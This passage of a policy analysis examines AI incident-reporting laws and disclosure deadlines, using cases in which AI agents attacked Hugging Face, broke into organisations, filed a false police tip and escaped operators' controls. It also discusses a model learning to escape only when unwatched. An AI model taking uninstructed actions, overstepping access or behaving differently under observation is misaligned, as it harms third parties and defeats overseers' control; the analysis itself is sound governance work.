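If the law did apply, OpenAI would have had until 3 August to report an incident it discovered on 19 July. OpenAI announced the incident publicly well before that deadline, but a blog post does not replace a report to the state.

Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the European Union's AI Act, but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the European AI Office, but its published timeline does not include the date, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did so within the five days that the voluntary Code of Practice allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. If that period began on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its models with the attack, it ended on 25 July.

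One reason a similar incident might escape the European reporting duty is that the Act mainly covers models on the market. The model most responsible for the attack was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI could have argued more strongly that it had nothing to report.

No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on Anthropic's cases. The four break-ins probably fell outside California's definition too, because they caused no reported injuries and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. The European position is less clear, because a break-in at another organisation could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, and some of the models were early or internal versions. In its July report, Anthropic listed its testing partner and the three affected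 organisations among those it had told, but no regulator. The false police tip was probably not reportable in either place, since it caused no known injury or serious damage.

Some of these events would count as "control incidents" under newer federal guidance. In October, three US agencies published voluntary practices that define the term as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. As Hoefer explains, the definition applies even if nobody outside the company is affected, and the agencies also want to hear about near misses. The visa applications look like a control incident. But the practices are voluntary, so a developer that did not disclose such an incident would not break the law by ignoring them.

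Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the reporting law, which the company originally opposed. A broader duty would make OpenAI's competitors disclose similar incidents, so the request may serve the company's interests as well as the public's.

The state has meanwhile used other laws. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance, as L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger protections. The claims are still allegations, and they concern safety and misleading statements rather than a missed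 reporting deadline.

Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, the month before it revealed the figure of more than 80 losses of control. The investigation therefore seems to have uncovered information that the reporting law had not. Other developers may notice that OpenAI's account of its failures became part of the case against it. Hoefer observes that a candid incident report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. That gives developers a reason to say less in voluntary reports, although it is too soon after the lawsuit to tell whether they have.

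### When securities filings mention AI risks

Companies with shares traded in the United States must describe in regular SEC filings the risks that matter to investors, an older duty that can reveal AI risks before an incident. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether companies had named the relevant kind of risk in these filings before AI systems caused harm.

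The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and used AI models to sort both into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, the company involved had made suitable filings both before and after the event. The researchers then checked whether each set of filings mentioned the incident's type of risk.

| Did the filings name the type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
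|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk before almost half the incidents, but this is weak evidence that they foresaw particular incidents. A filing counted as a match if it named the right type of risk, even in a general sentence about the company's AI. When Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, they still found an earlier disclosure for 45%. The overall figure may therefore mostly reflect how many kinds of risk companies list.

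Filings named the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Random shuffling produced a much smaller difference in earlier disclosures. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms that could cost them money and leave out harms to the public. This is roughly the pattern to expect, because the disclosure rule was written for investors.

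Incidents seldom changed what companies wrote in their filings. When an incident involved a type of risk that earlier filings had not mentioned, companies added that risk afterwards in only 9% of cases. Where a company had already named the risk, it left the passage unchanged in 45% of cases and made only general edits in another 44%. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7%, so an investor who relied on these filings would usually learn about possible risks but not about incidents that had already happened.

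Companies with a low reporting rate may still have complied with the law, because a misleading chatbot answer may be serious for the person who receives it but too small to matter to an investor in a company the size of Alphabet. Disclosure has also improved. The share of incidents whose type of risk appeared in neither set of filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The improvement began after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and spread across many kinds of risk, so the researchers could not attribute it to any one law.

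The databases depend heavily on news coverage, so the study misses incidents that no journalist heard about. It also excludes private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose incidents make up the timelines above. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, so investors may soon be able to compare its description of AI risks with the incidents it has already disclosed.

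## Choosing deadlines for AI incidents and safety findings

No study has compared AI developers under different disclosure deadlines, so lawmakers setting one must rely partly on evidence from elections, finance and medicine. They face six main choices: when developers must disclose safety findings, whether they must then wait, what starts the reporting period for an incident, how many stages a report has, how to keep developers testing, and how to treat previews and internal models.

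### Which evidence applies to AI developers

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they release new ones often. Anthropic released one model on 22 September 2026 and two more 48 days later, on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. So a report published a month after one release can still influence the next. For the same reason, after-the-fact disclosure should restrain a frontier developer more than it restrains a candidate running in their last election.

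The small number of companies also makes some evidence less useful. An average across thousands of device manufacturers is a poor guide to what four or five AI developers will do.

| Finding from another field | How well it applies to AI developers |
|---|---|
| Companies backdated share options when they supplied the date and had weeks to report | Well. Developers also supply the date on which they discovered an incident, and no share price would expose a false one |
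| Donors used new committees to stay unnamed until after a vote | Well. Calling a launch a preview is even easier than registering a committee |
| Notice and a waiting period deterred mergers between competitors | Fairly well. But merger officials apply a settled legal test, and nobody has an agreed test for when a model is too dangerous |
| Pilots reported their mistakes in return for a waiver | In part. A waiver could work for companies, but anonymity is hard to offer when there are so few |
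| Medical trials registered in advance reported fewer successes | In part. Developers could also name their tests in advance, but the medical evidence doesn't show that registration caused the change |
| Brazilian voters punished mayors when damaging audits came out before the election | Poorly. Corruption harmed those voters directly, while the worst AI risks fall mostly on people who aren't the developer's customers |
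| Most drug and device reports arrived on time | Poorly. The figures cover events that companies had already noticed, and AI developers have been slowest at noticing |

Elections also differ from AI launches in that a candidate can't move polling day, while a developer can bring its launch forward to avoid a rule or push it back to comply.

### Safety findings before, at or after release

Existing rules let developers deliver a safety report at release or, in Europe, sometimes shortly afterwards. A stricter law could require them to publish it a fixed time before release, such as the 21 days in the original JOBS Act.

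An earlier deadline would give readers time to check the report. Gratton and colleagues' model predicts that a developer with weak results would prefer to publish at the last moment, and an earlier deadline would prevent this. If the developer's staff behave like Tetlock's participants, they may also admit more doubts in a report drafted before executives approve the launch than in one drafted afterwards.

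An early report may describe a version of the model that later changes, and it could tell attackers what the model can do. An attacker who reads it three weeks before release gains little, because outsiders can't use the model yet, unless the attacker can steal it or a rival product has the same ability. The risk is greater on launch day, when readers can immediately try what the report describes. Whatever the date, the public report should leave out instructions for reproducing a dangerous result.

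Publishing the report in stages would largely solve the problem of premature claims. A developer could publish its list of tests and pass marks before testing begins, the results two or three weeks before launch, and a short update on launch day. Readers could then see whether a promised test was missing from the results. The Midas Project found the gaps in OpenAI's system cards by making this kind of comparison.

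An early report can still be evasive. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praises the risk reports that some developers have published but doubts that a law could require such reports in a way that would be hard for an unwilling company to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law that is separate from its own safety policy.

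The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing California's law, accepts that companies hold much of the expertise. It proposes letting them design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while government bodies check what they say. It also acknowledges that California still needs to build its capacity to evaluate models. Until the state does, an earlier disclosure deadline will mainly help journalists and outside researchers.

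The case for an interval is strongest when a company plans to let anyone download a model's weights, since it can't recall them. A three-week delay is then a small burden if outside scrutiny might catch a mistake before release.

### A waiting period before release or further research

A waiting period gives officials time to act on a report, but it also delays products that may be harmless and useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a version that avoids some of this delay. Nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

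Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March 2027. Its researchers could start using it to build the next one on 30 April under a 60-day wait, or on 30 May under a 90-day wait. Until then, they could work with older models, and the company could sell the new one. The wait would be awkward to enforce because a customer might be a rival developer.

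A waiting period only causes delay unless it is part of a disclosure system, in which someone receives information at the start and can act on it before the end, as in merger review. Amodei's outline includes both the information and the power to act on it. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, outside bodies would test the model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release.

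The FRONTIER Act would rely on emergency orders instead. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use for 45 days after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and that a final order could last 90 days. Amodei's plan, by contrast, would make the developer wait even if nobody has found a danger.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland assumed that every measure except the single postponement in the last row continues as AI research becomes automated.

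| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying voluntarily | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| One six-week postponement of a training run, also by Anthropic | 2 to 3 days, for the arrival of dangerous capabilities in general | – |

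These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and the first row is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Still, the comparison suggests that repeating a short wait for each model slows research more than postponing training once for longer.

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but considers it too short, and would rather pause AI research while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. Representative Casar wants to ban AI that people can't control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build very capable AI. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make such AI safe, and evidence about disclosure can't settle that.

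Rules in other fields give no particular reason to choose 60 days either. US merger authorities initially get 30 days to review a deal, and South Korean investors get 30 days after an insider gives notice, but both groups know roughly what to look for. METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of the Hugging Face attack 36 days after OpenAI announced its involvement. If that is typical, a month would be too short for outsiders to examine an unfamiliar failure, and two months would leave officials some time to respond.

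A voluntary wait is also hard to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run it postponed, and that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety research. A legal waiting period would have the same weakness unless inspectors could see which models the researchers were using and for what.

### What starts the clock for an incident

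Companies can't meet a deadline that starts when an incident happens if they haven't noticed the incident. A deadline that starts when they make their own judgement about the incident gives them room to delay. Starting the deadline at detection is the obvious compromise, but a company can then postpone it by not looking for incidents.

For AI, this drawback matters more than the length of the reporting window. Under a 72-hour deadline, Anthropic would have told the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip only six days sooner. If the law had required Anthropic to review its test records within 30 days, and the review had caught the tip, Anthropic could have told the police by 20 August, 48 days sooner than it did.

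Other developers have also been slow. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm one that happened in May, according to an executive at the security company Mitiga writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

A duty to report therefore needs a duty to monitor. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, propose that companies set targets for the average time they take to detect an incident, with stricter targets for riskier systems. Missing a target would trigger a further step, such as an outside audit. The researchers also reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that only about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents, though companies may do more than they publish.

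Their guidelines cover models already in use, but most of the serious cases of 2026 happened during testing. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that the think tank GovAI published in September 2026, recommends that reporting laws cover training, evaluation and internal use. A monitoring duty would need to cover these activities too.

Monitoring on this scale produces far more alerts than staff can read. The first stage of Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million records, none of which revealed another incident of similar severity. A law that set a 72-hour deadline for every alert would send officials huge numbers of false alarms. Automated monitors also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

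Two separate deadlines would be more workable. A company could have to report an incident within 72 hours of any employee or contractor reasonably suspecting it, and to review alerts that its own system rates as serious within perhaps 30 days. Missing the second deadline should normally lead to an audit, not a fine. Otherwise the rule would punish a company that searched its old records, as BD did with its medical devices, for what it found.

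Officials can't enforce a disclosure deadline without knowing when the event that triggers it happened. Sidhu and colleagues offer a reporting form with fields for when the incident started, was detected and ended, and the company can mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. California could easily add the detection date to its own form.

Outsiders can also supply some dates. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of identifying whose AI agent took an action. If a company can tell which developer's agent broke in, its complaint gives the regulator a date the developer did not choose.

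### A short notice first and a full account later

With a single deadline, lawmakers have to choose between a quick report and an accurate one. In Anthropic's July 2026 report, the basic facts held up better than the explanation, which shows why lawmakers should set an early deadline for the facts and a later one for the explanation.

An early notice should therefore stick mostly to facts. The form from Sidhu and colleagues begins with basic details about the system, the harm and the suspected causes, and companies can answer "unknown". The authority that receives the form records the time and assigns a number that links the form to the follow-up and final reports.

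For an incident detected on 1 March 2027, a staged rule might work like this:

1. By 4 March, the developer notifies the regulator and anyone whose systems the model entered.
2. By 31 March, it sends the regulator a full account, including the causes and planned repairs.
3. On 30 May, the regulator publishes the account, leaving out details that would help attackers.

The people affected should be notified in the first stage because they may need to search their own records, which organisations don't keep forever. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also emphasises getting timely information to the right people.

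The federal government has moved some way towards staged reporting. October's voluntary practices ask developers to inform the government and, where appropriate, the public as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They set no date for publication. Hoefer writes that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is designing a separate process for developers to report incidents to the White House task force.

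As with software flaws, publishing on a fixed date could help attackers if the developer hasn't fixed the problem by then. The risk may be greater for AI, because removing a bad tendency from a model may be harder than correcting a line of code. A regulator could grant an extension but announce it publicly, so that the incident couldn't be dropped without anyone noticing.

Later reports are of limited use if nobody can question them. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the FRONTIER Act because it would require few details in an incident report and give officials no power to demand documents. GovAI wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and checks that they make repairs and share the lessons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has also proposed an independent investigation agency.

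Such an agency would need a secure legal basis. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major computer attacks, was established under an executive order and could not compel evidence. The government dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating a breach of telecom networks.

Regular publication would also let outsiders measure whether AI is becoming safer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 self-driving vehicle incidents in a database that depends on news coverage and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. California's mandatory collision reports and mileage figures were a much better benchmark because they let the researchers calculate incidents per mile.

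AI developers could report the number of test runs along with the number of incidents, so that readers can calculate the failure rate. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about two per 100,000. If a developer doubled its testing and halved its failure rate, it would find about as many incidents as before, and without the number of runs it would seem to have made no progress.

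### Keeping developers looking for bad news

To stop earlier disclosure from discouraging tests, lawmakers can require the tests, send in outside evaluators or protect firms that report what they find.

Required tests prevent developers from choosing not to look for a danger, but only if somebody thought to list that danger. A developer can also prepare a model for a test it knows is coming. A regulator could borrow from Brazil's audit lottery, which mayors couldn't plan around, by adding unannounced, randomly chosen tests to a published set.

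Evaluators who work inside a company can look for problems that no list includes. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei proposed in September that every frontier developer give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, to check safety practices, examine how the company trains its models and report incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to do so. Mowshowitz writes that the evaluators have received less access than promised because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property. Bank supervisors work with confidential access, so concern about intellectual property is a better reason for strict secrecy rules than for keeping evaluators out.

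Mandatory reporting may also create a danger peculiar to AI. A developer that must report every time a model escapes from a test environment will want fewer escapes, and could train the model not to try. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the model might instead learn to try only when nobody is watching. Reports would fall in both cases, which is a good reason not to treat a fall as proof of safety. The warning is an argument about how training works, not a finding about reporting laws.

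Companies' fear of lawsuits like California's against OpenAI may be harder to overcome than their fear of regulators. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for candid, early reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, while penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting.

Amodei argues that following AI legislation should not shield a company from liability for harm. This is compatible with protecting confidential reports if the protection covers only the report and not the harm it describes. A victim could still sue over a break-in and obtain the developer's records through the courts, but couldn't use the confidential notice as evidence. Moran's bill takes roughly this approach with regulators. Victims would lose what may be the clearest record of what happened, but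 without protection the developer might never have written it.

A safe harbour also needs limits, or careless companies could use it repeatedly. The pilots' five-year exclusion after a violation would be too strict for AI developers, because a company with thousands of staff running millions of tests is likely to have some violation on its record. It would suit them better to protect each report made within the deadline, and to withdraw the protection if the company failed to make promised repairs.

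### Previews, internal models and near misses

A developer can sometimes avoid a deadline by relabeling the event, for instance by describing a release as experimental or as an evaluation.

A law could define a model's release by who uses it, whatever the company calls it. For example, it might treat any version as released once outsiders pay for it or more than 1,000 of them have access. Companies may try to stay under a fixed number, as some do by keeping mergers below the reporting threshold, so the law would have to add up users across related previews. South Korea similarly adds up an insider's separate trades.

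Developers can reasonably reply that small previews help them find faults before a full launch. A two-page notice to the regulator, listing the known dangers and the number of testers, would keep most of that benefit. The full report could wait until the preview grew past the limit.

Internal models need a different boundary because they never trigger the public report. Amodei's proposed risk assessments would cover them, but developers make so many experimental versions that assessing every one could become unworkable. Requiring assessments only for models that are significantly more capable than the last assessed version, or that can act on the internet with little supervision, would focus attention on the cases most likely to matter.

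GovAI wants to require developers to report near misses, which raises a similar question of scope. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the October federal practices define a near miss as an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an incident. That definition could cover many failed attempts to get past a control. The same practices exclude actions caused by an outside attacker's instructions, so a developer could avoid reporting by blaming an attacker.

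In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Wei and Heim study nine safety-critical industries and discuss how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. CSET also favours a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting. AI developers could be required to report serious near misses, such as an agent reaching an outside system but doing no damage, within days. They could report minor ones in a quarterly count, which officials could use to spot a recurring weakness without reading thousands of separate reports.

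### A dangerous ability found 40 days before launch

The following example uses invented figures to show how these choices interact. A developer plans to launch a model on 13 April 2027. On 4 March, its staff find that the model can substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon. Launching on time would earn the developer $100 million, and each day of delay would cost $1 million. Repairing the model would take 60 days and cost $5 million.

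The developer has four options:

- **Disclose.** It launches on time without the repair and reports the danger openly. The reaction costs $40 million, leaving 60.
- **Delay.** It repairs the model and launches on 3 May, 20 days late. It earns 100 − 20 − 5 = 75.
- **Retest.** It runs an easier test for $2 million, reports only that result and launches on time. If the first result comes out, it loses $60 million.
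- **Relabel.** It sells the unrepaired model to invited customers as a preview from 13 April, and launches fully after the repair. The preview earns half the usual amount for 20 days, and there is a 10% chance that a regulator treats it as a release, which would cost $40 million. On average it earns 100 − 10 − 5 − 4 = 81.

One possible rule requires only a public report at launch, as California does. A second adds a confidential notice to the government within seven days of a dangerous finding, as Moran's bill would. A third keeps both requirements and makes the developer wait 30 days after filing its safety report before it can launch. It also counts previews as releases, lets outside testers repeat the tests, and lets officials block the launch.

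| Developer's choice | Report at launch | Report at launch, plus notice within 7 days | Notice, 30-day wait and outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose and launch unrepaired | 60 | 60 | Blocked |
| Delay for the repair | 75 | 75 | **75** |
| Retest and report the milder result | **86** | 50 | Blocked |
| Relabel as a preview | 81 | **81** | Blocked |

Under the first rule, the developer does best by retesting. Leaving out the first result would probably be illegal, but the table uses an assumed chance of only 20% that it becomes known, so the expected loss is $12 million. Relabelling is the better choice if that chance is above about 28%.

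The second rule makes hiding the result much riskier, with an 80% chance of exposure in the table, because officials can compare the notice with the public report. The developer could also withhold the notice, but Moran's bill would allow a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $66 million by launch day, when the notice would be 33 days late. With a 20% chance of being caught, the developer would earn about 73 on average, less than it would by delaying. Relabelling is now the most profitable choice, so invited customers use the dangerous model for 20 days.

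Only the third rule makes repairing the model the developer's best option. The rule's cost to the developer depends on when the 30-day wait begins. If the developer can file its report on 3 April and update it during the repair, the wait ends on 3 May and adds no further delay. If the wait can't begin until the repair is complete, the launch moves to 2 June and the developer earns only 45. A rule drafted to start the wait only after repairs could therefore do much more damage to useful products than one that lets the two overlap. None of the three rules stops the developer's own staff from using the unrepaired model in the meantime.

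The table also assumes that the developer ran the test. Suppose it suspected the danger but chose not to test, and there was a 30% chance that the ability would be discovered after launch and cost it $60 million. It would earn $82 million on average. That is less than the $86 million it could get by testing and hiding the result under the first rule, but more than its best option under either of the other two. The stricter rules work in this example only if the law also requires the test.
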